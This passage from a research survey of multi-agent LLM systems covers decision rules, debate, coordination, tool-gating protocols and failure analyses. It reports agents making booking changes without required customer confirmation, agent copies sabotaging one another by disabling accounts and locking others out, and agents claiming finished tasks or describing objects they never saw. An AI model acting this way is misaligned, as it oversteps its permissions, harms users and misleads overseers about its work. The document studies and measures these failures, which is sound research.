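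- **Consensus:** Agents speak in turn, and each states whether it agrees with the previous message. The discussion ends once enough agents in a row agree, and the last speaker gives the answer. Majority consensus needs more than half the agents, supermajority more than 66 percent, and unanimity all of them.
- **Voting:** Agents discuss for three rounds, write their final answers and vote on them. After a tie, they discuss for another round and vote again. If no answer has won after five rounds, the team returns the first agent's answer. Depending on the rule, agents cast one vote, rank the answers, divide up to 25 points among them, or approve as many as they like.
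- **Judge:** Agents discuss for three rounds and write their final answers. A new agent then reads those answers and writes its own.

These votes come after discussion, unlike the votes on independent first answers that did well in the debate experiments.

Suppose three agents must find the date 30 days after 15 January. The answer is 14 February, because 16 of the 30 days fall in January. Two agents treat 30 days as a month and first answer 15 February, while the third counts correctly.

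Under majority consensus, the first agent proposes 15 February and the second agrees. Two of three is a majority, so the discussion ends before the third agent writes anything. A vote on the three agents' first answers would also have returned 15 February, but it would have shown the two-to-one split.

If the agents must be unanimous, the discussion has to continue. The third agent objects and writes out the count, the other two check it and find their mistake, and all three settle on 14 February. But the third agent might instead give in to end the discussion, and all three would then agree on a wrong answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models how this can happen, with agents first stating the group's answer without believing it and then coming to believe it.

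*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports a case in which a team of agents rejected a correct minority answer. Three agents based on GLM-4.6V had to decide whether the ventricles in a medical image were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly said they were, but the cardiology and internal-medicine agents said they were normal. The system returned the majority's answer without checking the image again.

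A judge can choose a minority answer because it reads the agents' reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* tested a method that examines the evidence separating the competing answers. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the method found the correct answer to 65 percent of school mathematics questions and 82 percent of competition questions. When the majority was right, the method kept the correct answer for 97 percent of school questions and 92 percent of competition questions.

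### Knowledge and reasoning tasks

The table gives average scores for each family of rules, with the 8B model's score first and the 70B model's second. The single agent reasoned step by step. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where answers earn partial credit for overlapping words.

| Task | One agent | Consensus | Voting | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 / 75.5 | 54.0 / 72.7 | 51.7 / 73.8 | 53.7 / 72.2 |
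| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 / 60.8 | 36.0 / 57.2 | 31.1 / 54.6 | 33.5 / 58.0 |
| Specialist science (GPQA) | 29.9 / 45.9 | 31.0 / 45.2 | 29.7 / 44.6 | 27.6 / 42.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 / 68.0 | 43.6 / 56.4 | 56.7 / 69.9 | 57.2 / 65.7 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 / 78.2 | 58.4 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 80.5 | 53.7 / 82.9 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 / 66.8 | 28.4 / 60.9 | 54.8 / 59.6 | 59.3 / 64.2 |
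| Hard mathematics | 8.7 / 26.7 | 9.7 / 23.2 | 8.4 / 12.0 | 9.2 / 19.2 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the 8B model's results that consensus is better for knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average, and voting is better for reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points. Two thirds of the advantage for voting comes from the murder mysteries, where the 8B model had trouble following the prompt both alone and under consensus. The 70B model had no such trouble, and it scored slightly higher on these mysteries with consensus than with voting. Over the same six tasks, the 70B model's average advantage was only 0.7 points for consensus on knowledge tasks and 4.4 points for voting on reasoning tasks.

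Nearly all of that remaining 4.4-point lead comes from SQuAD 2.0, which includes some questions that can't be answered from the supplied text. In the 8B teams, voting did better on answerable questions and consensus on unanswerable ones. Kaesberg suggests that agents can vote for a tempting false answer, but that several in a row are less likely to accept it. Consensus may also just make teams more inclined to say that there is no answer, in which case the better rule would depend on how many questions are unanswerable.

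The thesis also tests hard mathematics, which the shorter paper omits. On these problems, voting lowered the 70B model's score from 26.7 percent to 12.0 percent, while consensus reached 23.2 percent. Voting is therefore not a safe default for reasoning tasks. A single 70B agent also beat the average for all three families on five of the seven tasks.

Small differences in score between rules are hard to interpret. With three agents, two make up 66.7 percent of the team, so majority and supermajority consensus should be the same rule, but their scores differed by up to 3.9 points.

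*L-MAD* (2026) reports that on legal questions, consensus generally beat voting with models of at least 30 billion parameters, while voting won with 8B models. The paper attributes small models' failures to agents accepting the first or dominant argument. In Kaesberg's results, however, moving from 8B to 70B models improved consensus relative to voting on only two of the seven tasks, the murder mysteries and the hard mathematics.

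Approval voting failed because agents approved too many answers. With the 8B model on MMLU, 59 percent of discussions had no clear winner before the fifth round. Accuracy was 43.0 percent, compared with 53.3 percent when each agent had one vote.

### More rounds and independent drafts

Consensus teams averaged 1.42 rounds of discussion and voting teams 3.38, so the teams differed in how much they discussed as well as in their decision rule. Kaesberg estimates that consensus took about five times as long as a single agent reasoning step by step, and voting about 15 times as long. These figures are approximate because they include time spent in a queue.

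To test the effect of longer discussion, teams of 8B models talked for one to ten rounds on StrategyQA before a simple vote. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, but the results were noisy, and accuracy rose sharply at round ten. Increasing the number of agents from one to ten tended to raise accuracy.

Independent drafting had a clearer benefit. By default, the first agent proposed an answer and the others often polished it without offering their own. When every agent had to write a draft before reading the others', average accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 58.3 to 62.8 percent. The paper reports this gain as 3.3 points, but the difference is 4.5 points, which is the figure given in the thesis.

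A stricter version also limited agents to answers from the previous round, as in the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. It averaged 65.7 percent, but the baseline for that gain is a discussion in which agents speak in sequence, not a vote without discussion.

More varied answers were not always more accurate. Prompting agents to be critical made their final answers about as varied as the stricter drafting rule did, but accuracy reached only 59.4 percent. Letting agents share their reasons but not their final answers made their answers more alike and lowered accuracy to 51.9 percent.

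Agents also accepted answers too readily after reading how the team had reached them. When Kaesberg and colleagues showed an agent only the team's final answer on StrategyQA, it objected about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent when they also showed it the discussion. The 8B teams got roughly four in ten of these questions wrong, so agents that had read the discussion must have accepted most of the wrong answers.

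### Faster convergence and less varied argument

Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, measured how quickly agents agree, not whether they are right. Agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and gpt-oss-20b forecast how events would affect inflation. They considered 20 events, five times each, for two rounds under four protocols:

- Agents read only messages from earlier in the same round.
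- Agents read only messages from the previous round.
- Agents read messages from the previous round, but a judge model influences the speaking order and silences the lowest-ranked agent in round two.
- Agents read nothing from one another.

Convergence is the share by which the forecasts' variance shrinks:

C = 1 − (variance in the last round / variance in the first round),

with negative values set to zero. The protocol with silencing scored between 0.21 and 0.32 higher than the other three.

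Zargari Marandi also measured how varied the agents' responses were, based on how few words they had in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, variety was 0.054 to 0.078 lower in all three debating protocols than when agents worked alone. It did not differ detectably among the three, even though one converged faster than the others, so the loss seems to come from reading other agents' messages rather than from agreeing quickly.

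Silencing an agent could also raise the convergence score without changing anyone's forecast. Suppose the first forecasts are 1, 2 and 6 percent, the third agent is silenced, and the other two repeat their forecasts. If the calculation drops the silent agent's forecast, the score is above 0.9.

### Whether agents share a picture of the world

Agents that agree on a plan may still have different beliefs about their surroundings. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tested this with two agents in a simulated house, one controlling a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. The agents start in different rooms, and each knows only what it has explored. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch on objects.

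The agents either could not communicate, had to use an action to send a message, or could attach messages to their actions without using an extra one. The table shows the main results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two agents conflict if they choose the same action on the same object at the same time.

| Communication | Tasks completed, % | Choices in conflict, % | Dialogue turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
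| None | 70.6 | 94.1 | 0 |
| Messages use an action | 52.9 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41.2 | 22.4 | 13.4 |

Letting agents talk greatly reduced conflict but lowered success, even when sending a message did not use up an action. When messages did use an action, success also fell by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 points for Mistral Large. Duplicated work may have served as a backup when one agent failed, so less conflict does not necessarily mean better teamwork. The sample size is also uncertain, because the success rates reported for Sonnet are impossible with the stated 80 tasks but would all be possible with 51.

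To compare the agents' understanding of the house, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür recorded what each agent had seen and what its partner had told it about. Overlap is the number of items in both agents' records divided by the number in at least one. If each agent has seen six objects and four of them are the same, overlap is 4/8, or 0.50. If the robot then tells the humanoid about the two objects that only the robot has seen, overlap rises to 6/8, or 0.75. If it instead mentions two objects that neither agent has seen, overlap falls to 4/10, or 0.40.

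In the experiment, silent agents ended with an overlap of 0.92, mostly because they had explored the same places. When sending a message used up an action, overlap was 0.67 counting only what the agents had seen, and 0.51 counting what they had told each other as well. Neither agent had seen about two thirds of the objects they mentioned, which were either invented or anticipated. Without those mentions, dialogue would have raised overlap by 0.19 instead of lowering it by 0.15.

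The overlap score cannot fully distinguish accurate shared beliefs from shared mistakes, because the calculation adds a message's contents only to the recipient's record. An agent that reports a nonexistent cup may itself believe that the cup exists. If the calculation also added the two unseen objects to the robot's record, overlap in the example would be 6/10, higher than before the message. In one run, both agents believed they had finished a task when they had completed none of it.

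### A protocol that withholds tools

An agent can also agree to a rule and then break it. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a programming library that enforces the order of an agent's actions. The developer defines a finite-state protocol, which is a list of stages, the actions allowed at each stage, and the stage that follows each action. In the paper's refund example:

1. At the start, the agent can only verify the customer's identity. If that fails, the session ends.
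2. After verification, the agent can only propose a refund.
3. A person must approve or reject the proposal, and the session ends either way.

On each turn, the library offers the model only the tools allowed at the current stage. If the model calls any other tool, the library returns an error instead of running it. The library also checks in advance that every stage can lead to an ending, so the rules cannot leave the agent with no way to finish.

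Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The two-stage protocol unlocked the tools that change bookings when a customer's message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and locked them again after any other customer message. The simulated customers had instructions to resist the first request to confirm, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking".

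| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the program that blocked changes and the one that counted violations used the same test for "yes". That test would also accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violation rate is more informative. With cooperative customers, neither Haiku agent broke the rule, and both passed 44 of 50 tasks.

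Neither difference in task success was statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in success. If the Haiku runs are treated as independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference extends from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 1. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard Haiku agent passed, the Concordat agent had transferred a reluctant customer to a human. Sikaroudi then told the Concordat agent to keep asking for a clear "yes". With GPT-4.1, it transferred fewer customers than the standard agent, but this can't be attributed to the new instructions because the model had also changed.

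Task scores alone would have hidden most of the violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the booking ended up correct.

How a program responds to a violation also affects compliance and accuracy. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two responses in single agents that use tools. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning to the agent improved compliance for five of seven models and raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Ending the run was the worst setting for four of the seven, because the agent could not recover from its mistake.

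All of this evidence comes from single agents, so it bears only indirectly on teams, where a restriction may have to pass through several messages intact. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one agent identifies a restriction, a second writes the handoff, and a third acts on it without seeing the full policy. Under its basic instructions, the third agent stops for an explicit prohibition but not for a caveat, so a handoff that carelessly rewords a prohibition as a caveat can remove the restriction. *XFlow* (2026) describes software that turns a written protocol into controls on the whole team's actions, so the team would not rely on the handoff alone.

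### Measuring the cost of enforcement

To measure how a rule affects a team, researchers need to run the same team on the same tasks with and without the rule, and record accuracy, violations and tokens. They need to record violations because accuracy doesn't show whether agents made changes without permission, but counting only violations would favour an agent that never acts. The instructions should be the same in both runs, except for any that are part of the rule, and the test used to count violations should differ from the one that blocks actions.

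| Study | Comparison | Accuracy | Violations | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Teams under different decision rules | Yes | No, only failures to decide | Rounds |
| Zargari Marandi | Teams under different debate protocols | No | No | No |
| Dongre and Hakkani-Tür | Teams with and without messages | Task success | No, only conflicting actions | Steps and messages |
| Sikaroudi | One agent, with and without blocking | Task success | Yes | Dollar cost |
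| *AgentLTL* | One agent, with and without blocking | Yes | Yes | Length of run |

None of these studies meets the full standard for a team. Sikaroudi's study and *AgentLTL* come closest because they measure both rule-following and success, but they test single agents. Sikaroudi also gave extra instructions only to the Concordat agent, and these could account for part of any difference.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests deliberation with and without a requirement to reach consensus. However, it scores the group's decision when consensus is required and each model's own judgment when it is not. A cleaner test would combine the models' final judgments by the same voting rule in both cases.

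To study compliance with a rule, an experiment would need to run a team under four conditions: with no rule, with the rule only in the agents' instructions, with only a program that blocks violations, and with both. Comparing the results would separate the effect of telling agents about the rule from the effect of enforcing it.

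## Failure transcripts and large agent teams

Controlled experiments can show that a protocol changed a team's score, but often not when in a run it did so. A transcript, the record of every message and action in a run, can show where a team went wrong, though not what would have happened under another protocol. Batra and colleagues found that when most agents start with the same wrong answer, agents often settle on it even if they revise alone. So if two of three agents start with the same wrong answer and the third adopts it after one exchange, the exchange may not have caused the switch.

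### Failures in seven agent systems

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a list of 14 failure modes from transcripts of seven systems. One was ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. The models included GPT-4o, Claude and CodeLlama. Six human experts helped to build the list, and three annotators tested successive versions on a small set of transcripts. A language model then applied the final version to 1,642 transcripts. The modes fall into three categories:

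- Specification issues: agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history, or don't know when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment: agents restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore one another's input, or act against their own reasoning.
- Verification: agents stop too early, or check their work badly or not at all.

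About 32 percent of the labels fell under inter-agent misalignment. This is not the share of failed runs, because one transcript can have several labels. The largest failure mode in the category, an agent acting against its own reasoning, accounts for 13.2 percent of all labels and can happen without a partner. Leaving it out reduces the category's share to about 19 percent.

Withheld information made up only 0.85 percent of the labels, although it was the main cause of failure in the hidden-profile tasks. The difference is probably due to the kind of system. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Cemri and colleagues' list comes from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace, so their agents have less to withhold. The paper also concludes that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps do not arise when each agent has its own context. That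 seems too strong for repeated steps, because GLM-5.2 agents with separate contexts sent hundreds of duplicate messages in *CypherMAS*.

Researchers have to change the system and run it again to find out whether a diagnosis is useful. Cemri and colleagues tried two sets of repairs on ChatDev and reported gains in task success of 9.4% and 15.6%. These gains are better evidence about what caused ChatDev's failures than the frequency of any label.

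### Labelling 3,211 failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to debate. Teams of three, five or seven agents answered questions on finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge, or wrote programs. The agents used open models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most runs, they followed the usual debate procedure for up to five rounds and also read one another's stated confidence. A run stopped when the agents agreed, and if they never did, a moderator chose the answer. Some teams also had search tools, assigned roles or a supervisor.

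Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. The researchers labelled these 3,211 in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4-nano summarised what went wrong in each debate and proposed three to eight short tags, with evidence from the transcript.
2. It sorted the tags into six broad categories that the researchers had chosen in advance, leaving out any that did not fit.
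3. A program grouped similar leftover tags, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether each group needed a new label. The researchers split very large labels in the same way.

Three people then annotated each of 200 randomly chosen failures. They first described the errors in their own words, without seeing the list, and 93.4 percent of those errors matched one of the list's narrower labels. They then applied the list themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the automatic labels scored 0.91 against the final human labels for the broad categories and 0.84 for the narrower ones. Because all 200 debates were failures, this check does not measure how accurately the model labels successful debates.

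Recovery failures appeared in 94.9 percent of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4 percent. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main problem is often the failure to correct the first mistake, rather than the mistake itself. However, they define a recovery failure as a case where an error or disagreement appears and the group does not detect it, repair it or keep the better answer. Almost any debate that lasts several rounds and ends with a wrong answer meets this definition, so the high rate of recovery failures is almost inevitable.

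### Errors in successful debates

For comparison, Pitre and colleagues sampled 500 debates that ran more than one round and ended correctly, leaving out programming tasks, and found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them. The table compares these debates with failed ones on the same kinds of task. The last two rows are narrower labels within the recovery and consensus categories.

| Error | Successful debates, % | Failed debates, % |
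|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37 | 94 |
| Consensus | 51 | 93 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8 | 60 |
| Premature consensus | 20 | 71 |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups. The largest relative difference was in persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a flawed interpretation of the question after someone offers a correction or an alternative.

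But the model labelled failures and successes under different instructions. For failures, it had to explain why the debate had failed. For successes, it was not told the outcome and listed only errors that it could support with a quotation. A model told that an answer is wrong can easily label the reasoning behind it a wrong framing. The difference in instructions can also raise the error rate for successes relative to failures. Communication errors appeared in 34.6 percent of successes and only 18.4 percent of failures, which the researchers attribute mostly to the instructions. They therefore interpret only large gaps.

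Another experiment in the same paper suggests that even some large gaps may not be reliable. To train an early-warning program, Pitre and colleagues collected one correct and one incorrect debate on each of 152 questions. GPT-6 Luna labelled all 304 debates without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates, whereas the table shows it 3.5 times as often in failures. Removing hindsight may not be the only reason the gap vanished, because this experiment also used stricter conditions for the label and paired debates by question, which removed differences in difficulty. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for persistent wrong framing.

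The early-warning program predicted premature consensus one round ahead from changes in the agents' answers and confidence. It classified 66 percent of debates correctly, compared with 56 percent for a program that never gave a warning. Pitre and colleagues did not test whether acting on the warnings improves answers. Premature consensus was about as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that did not, so acting on a warning could also disrupt teams that were about to answer correctly.

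### Initial majorities and outvoted agents

Counting how answers changed avoids the labelling problem. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, teams corrected about 34 percent of wrong initial majorities and lost about 9 percent of correct ones. The initial majority was right in 39 percent of debates, and the final answer was right in 56 percent.

A 17-point gain would be unusually large for debate, but the study had no control in which agents revised their answers alone. On the medical questions, the initial majority answer was right only 7 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the final answer was right 63 percent of the time. Many agents initially gave reasoning but no answer, so part of the apparent recovery may come from agents later stating answers they had left out. On the ethics questions, accuracy fell from 70.5 to 61.5 percent, consistent with the controlled evidence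 that agents abandon correct answers.

Early agreement was a better sign of a correct answer than the agents' final confidence. When agents agreed in the first round, before reading one another's answers, they were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in longer debates. Agents probably agree early on easier questions, but a supervisor can still use early agreement to decide which answers to check. Stated confidence is less useful because by the final round it was nearly the same in failed debates, where it averaged 89 percent, as in successful ones, where it averaged 93 percent.

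### Retrieval and team size

Pitre and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from comparisons in which they changed one feature of a team and kept the questions the same. Giving agents retrieval, which supplies relevant passages from outside sources, cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 32.7 to 43.8 percentage points. Without retrieval, the agents had to answer from memory, and discussion could not supply a fact that none of them knew.

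Moving from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. Across the ten combinations of task and setting with results for both sizes, accuracy averaged 56.3 percent with three agents and 55.8 percent with seven. Accuracy changed much more within individual combinations. Teams with assigned roles improved from 39 to 51 percent on one set of multi-step questions but fell from 71 to 56 percent on ethics questions.

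Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but were worse at using a correct minority answer. In teams of three, an initially correct minority answer won in 7.9 percent of all debates and lost in 11.4 percent, compared with 2.5 and 17.7 percent in teams of seven. A lone dissenter in a team of seven faces six opponents instead of two, and the larger teams also included different models, so the number of agents may not be the only cause.

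Adding a supervisor made teams switch between answers less often but did not reduce failures overall, and assigned roles had no detectable effect. These results agree with the architecture comparisons, where the task mattered more than how the agents were organised.

### Agents that take on their partner's role

In an open conversation, an agent can also lose track of whom it represents. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations between two agents with separate goals, such as a customer seeking a good hotel room within a budget and a hotel seeking more revenue. It defines echoing as an agent abandoning its role and adopting its partner's. In one example, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted.

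The study included more than 2,500 conversations about hotel bookings, car sales, supply contracts and medical advice. In the three commercial settings, echoing rates ranged from about 5 to 70 percent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 64 to 73 percent in all three, while GPT-5 stayed between 2 and 10 percent. GPT-4o echoed in 58 percent of car sales but 17 percent of supply negotiations. GPT-4o was also used to label the conversations, and its labels matched human labels on 91.1 percent of 150 conversations.

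Telling customer agents to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing, and models with extended reasoning echoed only slightly less than those without it (32.8 versus 37.7 percent). In conversations with echoing, which averaged only 9.6 turns, echoing first appeared at turn 7.6 on average, so it may be related to closing a deal as well as to the length of the exchange.

A test that checked only for a booking or a sale would have passed every case of echoing that Shekkizhar and colleagues found, because they looked for it only in the 93.2 percent of conversations that ended in a completed transaction.

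Requiring each reply to have one field for the agent's role and another for its message reduced echoing to 9 percent among GPT and Claude Sonnet models. This figure can't be compared with the averages above, because the researchers could not test Gemini, which had some of the highest rates. The role field also reminds the agent of its role, so the improvement may not come from the structure itself. However, when the researchers reminded agents of their roles at intervals, the conversation became disordered.

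### Coordinated and independent search

The experiments so far mostly involved small teams. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the company's tests of much larger ones. In one test, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. They had identical instructions, separate virtual machines and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. Another agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid.

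The baseline was a group of agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates are the number of vulnerabilities divided by the number of tokens.

| | Independent agents | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Area searched | Core directories | Anywhere in the projects |
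| Found per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Found in core directories, per million tokens | 3.2 | About 5 |

The team found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities, but it used four times as many tokens and could search a larger area. About half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. The team's rate of about 5 is somewhat higher, and it includes tokens spent searching elsewhere. But the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, too few for a precise comparison.

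The count covers tokens the models generated, which suggests that it excludes tokens they read. If so, it omits much of the processing needed to follow a forum with 45 participants.

Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the team missed nine that the independent agents found. The team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may explain some of its success. Anthropic would need a third group of 45 agents, with the same freedom and budget but no forum, to separate the effect of communication from the effect of choosing where to search.

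### Building a game with up to 80 agents

An agent that misses a vulnerability doesn't hinder another agent's search, but agents programming a shared product depend on one another's code. Anthropic therefore had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some teams were told to organise themselves, some were divided into set groups such as core programming and play-testing, and some had a chief executive agent from which the others had to take assignments.

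These instructions made little difference. All the games ran at unplayable speeds and had confusing interfaces. Anthropic does not give separate scores for the three kinds of instruction, and the games were all too poor to reveal a modest advantage for any one of them. The rules apparently existed only in the agents' instructions, so the experiment does not test a hierarchy that software enforces.

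The models differed more clearly in how they combined their work. Agents submitted changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which become part of the product only when someone merges them. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of requests merged fell, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, the Sonnet team opened 876 requests and the Opus team opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents abandoned them.

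Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more of their changes, mainly because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and substantial file sharing. Merge rate alone therefore does not distinguish agents that cooperate well from agents that work on separate files, and neither merge rate nor file sharing measures whether the merged code improved the game.

### Identical choices, unshared facts and conflicting orders

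Copies of one model tend to make the same choice even when they need to divide the work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch with the same name. In another test, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

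A channel for discussion still doesn't ensure that agents use what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile decisions with two options, 400 for each model. Groups based on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups based on the other Claude models scored between 17 and 36 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100 percent. Having to communicate therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points for groups based on Mythos 5, and by much more for the other groups.

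Agents that are more willing to believe a lone source may also believe it when it is wrong. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. Anthropic argues that a general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical would improve results on one of the two tests but worsen them on the other.

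Agents can also do damage when they don't know what others are trying to do. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in different languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them and began sabotaging the others' work, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly stopping programs. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though some only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved after four hours. Anthropic did not test agents that knew about the conflicting instructions from the start, so it is unclear how much of the sabotage a short notice could have prevented.

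## Audits of how these comparisons are scored

Researchers compare protocols by scoring the agents' output, and the scoring method can favour one protocol. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, for example, debate beat voting on school mathematics with one answer-extraction program but lost to it with a stricter answer format. In 2026, several researchers re-examined their own or others' comparisons and found that some apparent effects of communication came partly or wholly from how they were measured.

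### A judge that counted reported errors

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents plan a trip. A planner writes the itinerary, a booking agent arranges flights and hotels, and an advisor covers weather and restaurants. The booking agent's instructions name the wrong city. In the no-sharing condition, the agents exchange no messages. Under full broadcast, each agent receives the other two agents' outputs, and each pair also exchanges summaries and looks for contradictions.

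The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each output with six true facts about the trip and listed every fact the output contradicted. With Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the share of contradicted facts rose from 28.9 percent without sharing to 55.4 percent under full broadcast. Rodrigues at first concluded that broadcasting had spread the booking agent's error to its teammates.

But suppose the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task specifies Barcelona. Although the planner has caught the error, a judge that flags any incompatible statement counts the sentence as a contradiction because it contains a wrong destination.

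Rodrigues therefore had three other models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, label how each output treated each fact. An asserted error is a wrong value that the agent states as its own claim or bases a plan on. An attributed error is a wrong value that the agent only reports as someone else's claim or as one side of an unresolved conflict. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all facts, using the label that most of the three models chose.

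| Condition | Asserted | Attributed | Both | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing (25 trials) | 12.5 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| Full broadcast (10 trials) | 10.4 | 36.9 | 47.3 | 55.4 |
| Difference | −2.1 | +22.0 | +20.0 | +26.5 |

Asserted errors did not rise (95 percent confidence interval −4.6 to +0.4 points). The planner and advisor wrote 50 of the outputs under full broadcast. By majority vote, the judges labeled 49 of these 50 as attributing the wrong city to another source and none as asserting it.

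Reporting alone can produce an effect of this size. Each trial's score averages eight outputs, five of them from the planner and advisor. The wrong city affects two of the six facts, the destination and the arrival airport. If all five outputs report the booking agent's error without adopting it, the score rises by 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 points, close to the measured contribution of 20.4 points.

Rodrigues withdrew the claim that broadcasting spreads errors, including the version in an earlier preprint. The preprint's runs saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score the agents' outputs.

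No human has checked the new labels yet, so they do not establish that broadcasting is harmless. With Llama-3.3-70B agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong city. In a later test with 40 trials per condition, Haiku agents' asserted errors fell by 5.1 points if two Claude judges had to agree on a label, but rose by 1.6 points if either judge's label was enough. The agents' instructions also asked them to flag conflicts, but attributed errors still rose under broadcast when Rodrigues removed those requests.

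In a follow-up with Claude Opus 5.5 agents, the problem was instead the limit of 3,500 tokens per reply, which cut off 305 of 1,440 replies (21.2 percent), 304 of them in the broadcast condition. Asserted errors fell from 15.0 to 1.7 percent, but unfinished replies have less room for assertions, so Rodrigues described this result without testing it. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and 16 trials per condition, no reply reached the limit. Asserted errors still fell, from 15.6 to 1.8 percent according to one judge and from 21.2 to 4.7 percent according to another. For these agents, reading one another's work seems to have reduced errors, the opposite of the original conclusion, although both judges were again Claude models.

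Task completion needs its own score, because a team that reports a conflict but never resolves it has still failed to plan the trip.

### A parser that missed agreements

Free text can also lose points when a program has to extract the answer from it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. In the basic version, one agent values A twice as much as B, and the other values B twice as much as A. Splitting both goods evenly is worth 300 points to the pair, while giving each agent all of its preferred good is worth 400. Efficiency is the pair's total divided by the best possible total, so an even split scores 75 percent.

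The agents negotiated in free text, in JSON with fixed message types, or in JSON with a program that checked each message before delivery. Each condition had 30 negotiations per model.

| Model and measure | Free text | JSON | JSON with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, agreements reached (%) | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, efficiency of agreements (%) | 75.3 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout, agreements reached (%) | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |
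| Llama-4-Scout, efficiency of agreements (%) | 76.1 | 83.5 | 82.8 |

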